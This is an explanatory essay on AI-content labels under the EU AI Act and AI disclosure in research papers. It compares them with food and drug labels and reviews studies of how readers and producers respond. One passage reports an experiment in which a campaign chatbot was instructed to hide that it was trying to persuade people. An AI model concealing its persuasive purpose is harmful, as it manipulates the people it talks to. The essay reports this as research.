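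Neither of the more specific icons fits the flood article. The Irish law firm Philip Lee explains that "generated" is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control beyond the prompt, while "modified" is for existing human work that AI has partly changed. AI wrote most of the first version of the article, and people changed it afterwards. If the newspaper chose to label the text anyway, only the plain "AI" icon would be accurate. That icon could also appear on a video that AI made from start to finish.

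According to the Code's preamble, the label is meant to inform people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Two letters may be enough for that purpose, but a reader cannot learn from them whether a person checked the quotations. The Code encourages companies to add a second layer, opened by clicking the icon, that describes what AI changed, such as a face. The Code does not supply common ways to describe AI's involvement, but a task force will work on them.

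### A picture's ingredients

A picture file can hold far more detail than an icon. The Code encourages AI companies to use the signed metadata to record the name of the system, the company, the time and the type of edit, such as removing an object.

The leading standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a picture, video or other file. The manifest lists actions, such as opening, cropping or adjusting colour, and can show that a generative model carried them out. It also lists the source files used to make the new one, which the standard calls "ingredients".

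Suppose an illustrator opens a real photograph of the town's main street and uses an AI tool to fill the street with water. He then pastes in a rowing boat from a second photograph and crops the result. The manifest would record each step and list two ingredients. The street photograph would be the parent, meaning the file he edited, and the boat photograph would be a component. If the boat photograph already had a manifest, the new one could include it, much as a food company lists the ingredients of chocolate chips in brackets.

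A C2PA manifest lists the editing steps as well as the ingredients, whereas a food ingredient list leaves out the cooking. But the manifest does not rank ingredients by size, so it cannot show that an added boat fills a twentieth of the picture. It also records a crop that trims some sky in the same way as a crop that removes a bystander. A reader would have to compare the original and edited pictures to see whether the edit changed the meaning, which is what matters under Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

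"Ingredient" here means a file that somebody supplied, not the data that the AI model learned from. A flood picture made entirely from a typed description might have no source files to list, even though the model was trained on millions of images. Separately, the manifest may not stay with a picture when people copy and share it.

Plain text is harder to label because words pasted into a web page cannot carry metadata, so readers of articles, papers and reports usually depend on the author's own statement.

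### Statements by researchers

Researchers have put the most effort into designing these statements, because journals and conferences ask for them. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes formats that vary in how much structure they impose. The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which Kari Weaver proposed in 2024, replaces "we used ChatGPT" with a set of categories for the author to fill in. GAIDeT sorts the tasks given to AI into broad and detailed types and sets out how much human oversight each needs. DAISY is a form that leads the author through the categories. Resnik and Hosseini, who focus on when to disclose, would make a statement mandatory for intentional and substantial use of AI, optional for editing or brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental help such as a suggested phrase.

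Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, studied what researchers want from AI disclosure statements and what they write in them. They first reviewed the rules of 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from the policies of professional societies, most often the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The societies had revised their policies one to four times since early 2023, making only minor changes. Two of the four main societies gave little guidance on when to disclose, and none specified what details a statement should contain.

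They then surveyed 109 computer science researchers, who each rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always disclose). The average was 2.95, close to "sometimes". Generating artificial data for experiments scored highest at 4.02, and proposing a new hypothesis scored 3.54. Translating a paper, which Article 50 exempts from marking, scored 3.31. Writing or editing code scored 2.96, and finding relevant literature scored 2.46. Polishing a paper's prose also scored near the bottom.

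Participants also rated the tasks at different levels of human involvement. Involvement was "high" when the author supplied most of the work and initiative and checked the AI's output closely, and "low" when AI supplied most of both and the author checked loosely. Compared with a question that did not mention involvement, low involvement raised the rated need for disclosure by about half a point, and high involvement lowered it by slightly less. The task made more difference, with ratings for synthetic data and literature searches more than a point and a half apart.

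These levels would be awkward on a label because each combines how much AI wrote with how much a person checked. AI drafted most of the flood article, which suggests low human involvement, but the editor checked the draft against the recordings, which suggests high involvement. Listing the two facts separately would be more useful than either "low" or "high."

Respondents disagreed considerably, and they were not representative of scientists in general. Their average age was under 27, nearly all worked or studied at universities, and about four-fifths were in India or the United States. Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited through their own networks and mailing lists, so people with strong views on disclosure may have been more likely to respond. The ratings are better evidence of how researchers rank tasks than of how many scientists want any particular rule.

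### What authors reported

For the last part of their study, Mohapatra and Pruthi collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two AI conferences. ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, encouraged authors to write a separate section in their own words. EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, let them disclose in either the paper itself or a submission checklist. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find and classify the statements. For a sample of 100 papers, its results on which ones had a statement fully matched those of human readers. It was slightly less reliable at identifying the tasks the statements described.

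About 64 per cent of papers submitted to ICLR contained a statement, as did 40 per cent of those accepted at EMNLP. These rates are high compared with science as a whole. Mirończuk cites work by He and Bu, who found explicit disclosure in only about 0.1 per cent of the journal articles they examined from 2023 onwards, although roughly 70 per cent of the journals had a policy on AI. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025.

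The AI conference papers mostly disclosed the uses that survey respondents cared about least:

| Task | Need for disclosure in the survey (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper's prose | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

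This comparison does not prove that authors are hiding anything. Almost anyone can use a chatbot to polish a paragraph, while few papers need synthetic data, so a low figure may only mean that few authors did the task. Mohapatra and Pruthi also suggest that researchers find polishing more acceptable, and therefore both do it and admit it more often. They had no independent record of how authors had used AI, so the table cannot show how many uses went unreported.

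The results on responsibility are stronger evidence of a gap, because any author who used AI can accept responsibility for the outcome. In the survey, 71 per cent of respondents wanted a statement to include this, but only 23 per cent of ICLR statements and 2 per cent of EMNLP statements did. Sixty-two per cent wanted to know how people had overseen the AI's work, but fewer than half wanted the name of the model. Respondents saw least need for a list of things that AI had not done, yet almost half the ICLR statements contained one.

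Most respondents wanted a few sentences or a short paragraph. At EMNLP, 91 per cent of statements were one or two sentences long. Statements in ICLR's free-text section were longer, with 41 per cent running to a few sentences, and included many more declarations of responsibility. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the ICLR sample, unlike EMNLP's, included rejected and withdrawn papers.

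Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. In it, the authors said that a language model had improved the wording of the paper, denied that it had played any part in the ideas or experiments, and accepted full responsibility. Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified the statement as AI-generated. Perhaps some authors asked a chatbot to write their disclosure, or perhaps a ready-made text circulated among them.

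The 95 papers account for less than 1 per cent of the ICLR statements. The text may be true of many of them, since polishing was by far the most common use, but readers cannot tell which authors checked it against what they had done. Mohapatra and Pruthi call such statements "performative", meaning that authors write them to comply with a policy rather than to inform anyone.

### A standard form

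Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard form that sorts tasks into three groups. Authors would have to disclose using AI to generate synthetic data, develop theories or propose hypotheses, the three tasks that scored at least 3.5 in the survey. Disclosure would be recommended for tasks that scored between 2.5 and 3.5, including translation and code, and optional for the rest. Conferences would put a fill-in template in the files authors use to prepare their papers. Authors would fill in the tasks, explain how they checked the AI's work and accept responsibility for the result.

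The template also requires authors to list the mandatory tasks for which they did not use AI, although survey respondents saw little need for such a list. Nutrition labels offer a good reason to keep it. If a cereal has no saturated fat, the company usually prints "0 g", so shoppers can tell "none" from "not stated". If a paper does not mention synthetic data, readers can't tell whether the authors used any.

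However, standard wording could make copying easier. Food labels have the same headings with different numbers underneath. In the template, the account of how the authors checked the work should differ most from paper to paper. In one of the template's examples, two authors tested AI-written code, a detail that would be hard to copy by accident into a paper without code.

The study's own disclosure shows that authors still have to choose what to disclose when they use a template. Mohapatra and Pruthi declare that they used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to speed up the extraction of statements, and that they checked the code by hand. The disclosure does not mention that Gemini classified all the statements, which they explain in their methods. Someone who read only the disclosure would miss AI's largest role in the research.

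Even a complete list of tasks would not show whether the authors can explain and defend the claims that AI helped to shape, which Mirończuk considers essential. He separates routine uses of AI from those in which its output determines what a paper argues. Suppose two researchers each ask a chatbot for sources. One reads every source and runs her own search as well. The other lets the chatbot decide which studies matter and builds his argument on them. Both could truthfully write "AI helped to identify relevant literature", a use that the survey respondents thought rarely needed disclosing.

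## How readers respond to labels

Most rules for AI labels assume that readers will use the information, for example to doubt a fake video, check a source or choose a different book. Food researchers have tested the same assumption about food labels for more than thirty years, often by recording what people buy. Experiments with AI labels are newer and mostly measure how people rate a text or picture just after seeing it.

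### Calories on the menu

Clarke and colleagues combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants in *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food or alcohol?*, a 2025 review for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who pool the results of health studies. For a 600-calorie meal, people who saw calorie labels chose 11 fewer calories, a reduction of 1.8 per cent. The reviewers have high confidence in this finding.

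In eight studies that measured what people ate, not just what they chose, labels reduced intake by 35 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The reviewers have little confidence in this figure because most of these studies were short and took place in laboratories. They think even the small effect on choices could matter across a whole population.

The effect of labels may also fade. *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks* describes an American fast-food chain whose customers ordered 60 fewer calories per transaction just after calorie labels appeared. Over the next year, the reduction shrank to 23 calories.

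An earlier meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found larger effects. It pooled 60 studies published between 1990 and 2014, according to Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018). Labels cut people's intake of calories by 6.6 per cent and total fat by 10.6 per cent, and raised their vegetable intake by 13.5 per cent. They did not significantly change intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains. Many of the studies were not randomised and some relied on people's own reports of what they ate, which may explain part of the gap between 6.6 and 1.8 per cent. Congress required nutrition labels to make people healthier, but too few studies measured weight or signs of disease to establish whether labels had done so.

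### Black octagons in Chile

With Chile's food labels, shoppers don't have to judge for themselves whether a calorie count is high. Since 2016, a packaged food or drink with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat has had to carry a black octagon on the front if it exceeds the legal threshold for any of these or for calories. The octagon has a short warning, such as that the product is high in sugar.

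Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, tracked the grocery shopping of 2,844 urban households from 2013 to 2019. They used purchases from the three years before the law to project what households would have bought without it. In the year after the limits tightened in July 2018, households bought 23 per cent fewer calories than projected from products over the limits, or about 52 fewer per person per day. They replaced some of these calories with other products, so their total fell by 36 calories, or 8.3 per cent. Most of the overall fall came from drinks. Richer and poorer households cut their total calories by similar amounts.

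These effects are large beside Cochrane's 1.8 per cent, but the octagons were only part of the law. It also restricted advertising to children, banned the sale of these products in schools and, from 2018, kept their advertisements off daytime television. Some companies changed their recipes, so a household's calories could fall even if it bought the same brands. The study cannot separate these causes, and some of its results changed when the researchers based their projection on a shorter period.

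Comparisons of label designs suggest that a warning has some effect by itself. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pools randomised and quasi-experimental studies. In these studies, nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, and traffic-light colours by 1.5. If 20 shoppers in 100 would choose the healthier soup without a label, about 47 would choose it with warnings and about 27 with traffic lights. Shangguan and colleagues had found no consistent difference between types of label, but their studies predate Chile's law.

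The people who use nutrition labels most tend to already have a reason to. In research covered by *Who Reads Food Labels?*, people with chronic diseases checked for particular nutrients more often, and knowledge of nutrition strongly predicted label use. People who ate the most fat were less likely to look for the fat content. A shopper with high blood pressure already wants to limit sodium, so the sodium figure helps her choose between two soups. An octagonal warning label can help even a shopper who has never thought about sodium, because the word "high" implies a recommendation.

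### Seventy side effects

Drug labels written for doctors have a different weakness. They can list too many side effects. In a 2011 paper, *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan counted the side effects on 5,602 American labels. The average label listed about 70. Labels for commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100, and some listed as many as 525. Duke said that much of this had less to do with dangerous drugs than with companies protecting themselves from lawsuits. A patient may sue over a side effect the company left out, while listing another costs the company almost nothing. The study did not test what doctors remembered, but a doctor with ten minutes for a patient is unlikely to get through 70 items.

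In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure usually fails, drawing on rules for mortgages, medical consent, website terms and many other transactions. Like Fung, Graham and Weil, they see disclosure as a series of steps, but they think the steps rarely all succeed. Many people dislike making unfamiliar decisions and skip the material. Those who do read it often lack the background to interpret it. Shortening each form does not solve the problem, because people must divide their attention among all the forms they meet that day.

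They also explain that disclosure laws keep multiplying because disclosure costs a government little and offends few voters, and because lawmakers tend to add more to a form when it fails. They think people mostly want advice rather than data.

Other legal scholars have disputed their conclusion. Richard Craswell argued in 2013 that critics often judge disclosure by the wrong standard. He thought a label that few buyers understand can still be worth having if its benefits exceed its costs, and that some disclosures work mainly by pushing sellers to improve their products. Ryan Bubb, reviewing the book in 2015, objected that shorter, better-designed forms might work even if long legal forms fail.

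The calorie studies partly support both sides. People do respond to one simple number on a menu, contrary to what Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general argument would suggest, but the effect is only 11 calories. The octagons, which are closer to advice, seem to have a larger effect. The same thinking has led drug researchers to develop the drug facts box, a short table of a medicine's benefits and harms.

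The EU's "AI" icon is short enough to avoid the complaint about length, but it gives information without advice, and someone scrolling through social media could pass dozens of icons in an evening. Longer statements have drawbacks too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how the amount of detail about AI use in news writing affects trust. According to the summary of the evidence in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026), detailed disclosures made readers check sources more but trust the news less and subscribe less, although they preferred detail.

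### What people think after seeing "AI"

Disclosing AI use can damage a person's reputation. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this for AI users such as supervisors, subordinates and professors, across tasks ranging from communications to data analysis to art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. According to LeeYouk and Karahalios, trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In their own account for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann report that trust falls further when undisclosed AI use comes out later. They do not know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

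These experiments measure trust in a person, but a newspaper reader may care more about whether the article is accurate. Researchers have found a smaller effect on perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. They came from a panel drawn at random from postal addresses, so the results represent Britain better than those of most such experiments, which recruit volunteers online. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT.

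The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. It slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no measurable effect on support for it or on general worry about misinformation. The label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.16 points less among participants who had first read a few neutral sentences explaining generative AI. Much of the doubt may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with AI, which was common in Britain in 2024.

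In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings, whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". It occurred because participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself.

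Readers who take a plain "AI" icon to mean that no one checked an article would be wrong about the French newspaper's flood article, which an editor checked. The icon's effect on their belief in the article would then depend on a mistaken guess about how the newspaper works.

Some recent experiments found no effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) asked 254 people to read one of two very short stories with a human byline, an AI byline or no byline. The byline made no reliable difference to how creative, enjoyable or original people found the story. With about 85 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the British survey. Readers who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more, even when the byline named AI.

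Without a label, readers have little basis for telling whether AI has altered a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had 214 people rate real LinkedIn posts and AI-polished versions. On average, readers trusted the two kinds equally. When asked which posts AI had altered, they were right 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated posts as more trustworthy and more transparent when the AI had been told to insert an idea that the author had never mentioned.

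In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated portraits. Some portraits had labels, and some of those labels were false. Brain responses did not differ between real and AI-generated faces, but they did change with the label. A viewer who cannot see any difference cannot tell that a label is wrong, whereas a shopper can at least taste that a "low-salt" soup is salty.

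### Persuasion

The most direct test of a label on a political campaign's AI-written messages is whether it makes them less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Each participant read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no author.

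The AI-written messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI-generated changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, a difference indistinguishable from zero. About 95 per cent of readers who saw the label believed it, so they had not ignored it. The researchers chose issues on which few people held firm views and had the AI argue from evidence and expert opinion. They suggest that an AI label might weaken emotional messages more.

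Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test with a live chatbot in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. They asked 1,500 British adults to chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone talked to the same bot, but the researchers varied the notice on the screen:

| What participants saw | Average change in opinion, on a 100-point scale |
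|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| The EU's "AI-generated" label, before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The bot's instructions included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. People who read these instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties for it.

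Almost everyone in the group with no notice already knew that they were talking to a machine, so the EU label gave people no new information, just as the word "manufactured" on a bottle of cola would not. The instructions gave people useful information they did not already have.

Disclosing the instructions halved the effect, but under favorable conditions, since the researchers chose 60 issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. They also could not tell which part of the notice mattered most. People may stop noticing such warnings after seeing many of them. A campaign would also have to reveal its real instructions, and a dishonest campaign could publish harmless ones instead. Still, the EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they target people using personal data, to explain how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending that approach to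 chatbots.

### The posts without a label

When fact-checkers label some stories as false, readers give more credit to the unlabeled ones, as if someone had checked those too. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. It could be worse for AI labels, which do not indicate whether a claim is true or false.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Participants judged whether the claims in social media posts were true. Some posts had photographs and others had realistic AI images, and each kind came with both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on each AI image, and a third saw labels with some mistakes. Compared with the group that saw none, people in the labelled groups judged the posts as follows:

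| Claim and image | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, as lawmakers wanted, but only slightly. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1 per cent when it was not. When AI images were labelled, people also doubted true claims that had them, and more often believed false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as a reason to believe the post. They relied on the labels even though some were mistaken.

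The researchers measured the overall result with a score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which captures how well someone separates true claims from false ones. It depends on two shares: the true claims that the person believes (H) and the false claims that the person believes (F). The formula is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A reader who believes 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones scores −0.23 − (−0.71), or 0.48. A reader who cannot tell them apart believes equal shares of both and scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is very small and only just statistically significant, but the labels did not make people better at spotting falsehoods overall.

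*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, cites several 2026 papers with similar findings. They found that labeling some posts can make people more likely to believe misleading AI posts that have no label. This effect matters because platforms leave many AI posts unlabeled. In an audit that LeeYouk and Karahalios describe, only a third of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried a platform's label.

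Chilean shoppers also bought more of the products without an octagon, about 15 more calories per person per day. The missing octagon was useful to them because the law covers packaged food generally, so a cereal without one should be under every limit. But a picture without an AI label may be a photograph, an AI image that the platform missed, or an AI image that somebody posted for personal reasons and had no duty to label. A reader who treats all three as genuine would be better off if no picture had a label.

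### Which decision the label is for

A shopper with high blood pressure knows how to use the sodium figure on a food label. A reader who sees an "AI" label on a news site may want to know whether the story is true, whether someone is trying to fool her, who made the work, or whether a machine has taken someone's job. The label is much more useful for some of these questions than for others.

The icon is a poor guide to accuracy, because AI can translate a witness correctly and a reporter can misquote one without using AI. If readers rate all labeled content lower, they will also underrate accurate work, as they did in the experiments with headlines and images. They would learn more from a sentence saying that an editor had checked the quotations against the recordings.

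The EU intended its labels to prevent deception, and on a realistic picture an AI label does that. A reader who sees "AI" on the newspaper's image of the flooded street learns that no camera recorded it. Some researchers distinguish process labels from harm labels, which warn that an item may mislead. In work by Wittenberg and colleagues that LeeYouk and Karahalios review, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but harm labels were better at discouraging people from sharing them. A platform could put a harm label on an old photograph with a false caption, which no AI label would cover, but it would first have to decide that the post was misleading, and that takes more judgement than reading a file's metadata. With a persuasive chatbot, the deception is its hidden purpose, which was revealed by the label that included the bot's instructions but not by the plain one.

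Caring about authorship is closer to buying organic or kosher food, where a buyer can value how something was made without any evidence that the product differs. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit unlabeled pictures they like to human makers, whatever the pictures' source. The study could not establish whether people like a picture because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it. It also had no data on purchases. But someone who wants to pay a human painter has a clear use for the label, and would also want to know how much of the work the painter did.

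People also now use the phrase "AI-generated" as an insult. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. About 4 per cent of the reviews suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 35 per cent for books about generative AI, though that figure rests on only 37 reviews. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used the phrase to mean shallow or formulaic writing. Buyers may therefore take a careful author's disclosure of AI help as a sign of poor quality.

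Readers can learn almost nothing from the icon about how AI use affects workers. A newspaper may have used an AI picture because no photographer could reach the town or because it had just dismissed its photographers, and the icon would be the same. A reader worried about translators' jobs would see no label, since Article 50 exempts translation. The reason for using AI does seem to matter to people. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe an experiment by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better to AI news images when the publisher said it was protecting people's privacy than when it said it was saving money, although they still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

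LeeYouk and Karahalios built a prototype that gives viewers more detail than an icon. Someone who posts an image can mark which parts AI changed, name the tool, attach the original and explain the purpose, and viewers can blur the generated parts. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images of the conflict between the United States and Iran, the viewers drew on these details to judge the posts. Viewers who approved of the disclosure did not always trust the image more. This is sensible, because a full account of how an image was made does not establish that the event took place. The trial cannot show whether people would open the details in a feed of hundreds of posts, because it had few participants and they examined only a handful. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict that most people would not.

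Before building the prototype, the researchers interviewed a creator who makes finance posts for an Instagram magazine and sometimes uses AI to extend an image to fit the page. The creator had not labelled these edits, partly because they feared viewers would think AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

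## How producers respond: reformulation, gaming and silence

Like a food company facing a new government-mandated label, the finance creator who left the label off worked out what it would cost and looked for a way to avoid that cost. Much of the benefit of food labels comes from companies making this calculation, and so does much of the gaming. If a company takes some salt out of its soup, even shoppers who never read the Nutrition Facts panel eat less salt.

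### Changing the recipe

*Reformulation* means changing a product because its label would otherwise look bad. The meta-analysis of food labels by Shangguan and colleagues also pooled a few studies of how companies responded. After labelling, products contained 64.3 per cent less artificial trans fat and 8.9 per cent less sodium. Calories, saturated fat and fibre did not reliably change.

American companies have had to print the amount of trans fat on the Nutrition Facts panel since 1 January 2006. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* describes substantial changes to packaged food after that date, as manufacturers reduced or removed trans fat. They could often switch to other oils that did the same job. The label was probably not the only cause, since doctors, journalists and city governments were attacking trans fat at the same time.

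Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals before and after Chile's law on black octagon warning labels took effect in June 2016. The law initially required an octagon on cereals with more than 22.5 grams of sugar or 350 calories per 100 grams. After it took effect, many cereals sat just below the limits, a pattern that economists call *bunching*, because the label is all or nothing. Cutting a cereal's sugar from 24 grams to 22 removes the octagon, but cutting it from 40 grams to 38 does not. On average, sugar concentration fell by 11.5 per cent and calorie concentration by 2.8 per cent.

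Companies had good reason to avoid the octagonal warning label. When it appeared on cereals that shoppers had wrongly believed to be low in sugar and calories, demand fell by 40 per cent relative to cereals without the label, and it stayed down. Labelled cereals that shoppers already knew to be sugary lost only a few buyers for a short time.

Barahona and colleagues built a mathematical model of the cereal market to separate the companies' contribution from the shoppers'. They measured *consumer welfare*, an estimate in money of how much better off shoppers are after counting health, taste and price. If companies had changed nothing, the octagons would have raised consumer welfare by an amount equal to 1.1 per cent of cereal spending. Compared with that gain, the benefit was 7 per cent smaller when companies could change only their prices, and 70 per cent larger when they could also change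 their recipes. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and on a survey in Argentina of what people believe about cereals that carry no octagons.

The limit that best informs shoppers is the one that best separates healthy cereals from unhealthy ones. A regulator who expects companies to react should set it lower, so that they take out more sugar. In the model, the lower limit cuts sugar intake by a further 38 per cent.

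How much companies reformulate depends on what the ingredient does in the food. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the work to all the food that Walmart sells in Chile. Companies changed the recipes of almost every yogurt over the limits, but of only 5 per cent of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with cheap sweeteners that taste similar. In a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, and a cookie made with sweetener may crumble. When the limits tightened, companies in the categories that were easy to reformulate changed their recipes again, to just under the new limits. The new recipes may not be better by every standard. A soft drink sweetened with sucralose avoids Chile's sugar octagon, but the draft American definition would count it as ultra-processed.

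Labels that interpret nutrition figures for shoppers, such as traffic lights, seem to push companies to change their recipes more than labels that only report the figures. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 26 articles on labels and recipes. Interpretive labels led to reformulation in all but one of the studies that examined them, while two studies of labels that only gave figures found no effect. Two studies is very few, though, and companies did respond to the trans fat line, which was a bare number, perhaps because the press had already taught shoppers that any trans fat was bad.

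### Zero grams and added sesame

Companies can also improve the number on the label without improving the food by much. A label can list any amount of trans fat under half a gram per serving as "0 g". Someone who eats five servings a day of a cracker with 0.4 grams per serving therefore takes in 2 grams, close to the limit of about 2.2 grams that the World Health Organization recommends for an adult on 2,000 calories. A manufacturer whose cracker has 0.6 grams needs to remove only a little over 0.1 grams to print the same "0 g" as a rival that has removed all of it. Until the FDA banned partially hydrogenated oils, a careful shopper could catch this by looking for them in the ingredient list.

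Small servings make the effect stronger. A Tic Tac mint is mostly sugar, but it weighs just under half a gram and one mint is one serving, so the American label legally lists 0 g of sugar. A can of cooking spray can be almost entirely oil and still be legally labelled "0 calories", because the serving is a quarter-second spray, which weighs 0.25 grams. Someone who sprays a pan for three seconds uses twelve servings, or 3 grams of oil, which is about 27 calories.

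The sesame case is stranger, because companies changed their products for the worse and labelled them truthfully. In 2021 Congress made sesame the ninth major allergen that food labels must declare, from 1 January 2023. People with the allergy had campaigned for the law. Sesame seeds and flour spread easily through a bakery, so a company that made sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment now had to clean it thoroughly between batches or keep the two products apart. It could not print "may contain sesame" instead of cleaning carefully, or list sesame as an ingredient of a bun that had none.

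Some bakers added a little sesame flour to their plain buns and declared it on the label because this was cheaper than keeping sesame out. The restaurant chain Olive Garden added it to its breadsticks. The practice was legal, though the FDA discouraged it. People with sesame allergies got accurate labels but lost breads they had eaten safely for years.

The bakers did this because leaving sesame off the label of a bun that contained traces could make a customer seriously ill and force a recall, while declaring it lost them only the few customers who avoid sesame. Any rule that punishes a missing label but not an unnecessary one gives producers a similar reason to label too much, as drug companies do when they list 70 side effects.

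### The same moves with AI

Magazines and researchers that face an AI disclosure rule have similar options. They can use less AI, keep their use just below the disclosure threshold, label everything, or say nothing.

Using less AI is the closest equivalent to reformulation, but it does not reliably improve the product the way taking sugar out of a cereal does. An article may get better if the newspaper sends a photographer to the flood instead of generating an image, or worse if a reporter with weak Arabic translates the interviews in a hurry. The exemption in Article 50 for text that an editor has reviewed comes closest to encouraging useful reformulation, because a newspaper can avoid the label by adding a check that readers should welcome. But newspapers could easily bunch at the minimum, because an editor who skims the draft for two minutes may claim the same exemption as one who checks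 every quotation. The rule has applied only since August, so nobody has yet measured how newspapers use it.

Researchers have been able to rely on a similar exemption for longer. According to Gray (2025), *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, the most widely accepted position is that copyediting needs no disclosure. This leaves the decision to the author, since the journal doesn't know whether the chatbot fixed commas or wrote the paragraph.

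Some authors keep using AI but remove the signs of it. In early 2024 several studies listed words that chatbots use too often, such as "delve", and reporters publicised them. Gray reports that the best-known words became less common in new papers almost at once, while less famous ones kept spreading. Avi Staiman, who owns a company that edits researchers' manuscripts, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, that demand for help making AI-written text look human is surging. These authors resemble a cracker company that gets under half a gram, improving its label while hardly changing the product.

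Producers could label everything as AI-generated, much as some bakers added sesame to their buns and declared it. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's policy, which Mohapatra and Pruthi reproduce, authors who are unsure whether to disclose should do so. The policy's sample disclosure says that ChatGPT generated parts of the work, "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who pasted that into every paper would comply but tell readers nothing. A publisher could do the same by printing "may include AI-generated material" at the foot of every page. Readers who wanted work by people would then struggle to find it, like shoppers looking for buns without sesame.

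Most authors who use AI do not disclose it. A Chilean cereal company cannot as easily leave the octagonal warning label off a high-sugar product, because any laboratory can measure the sugar.

### How many say nothing

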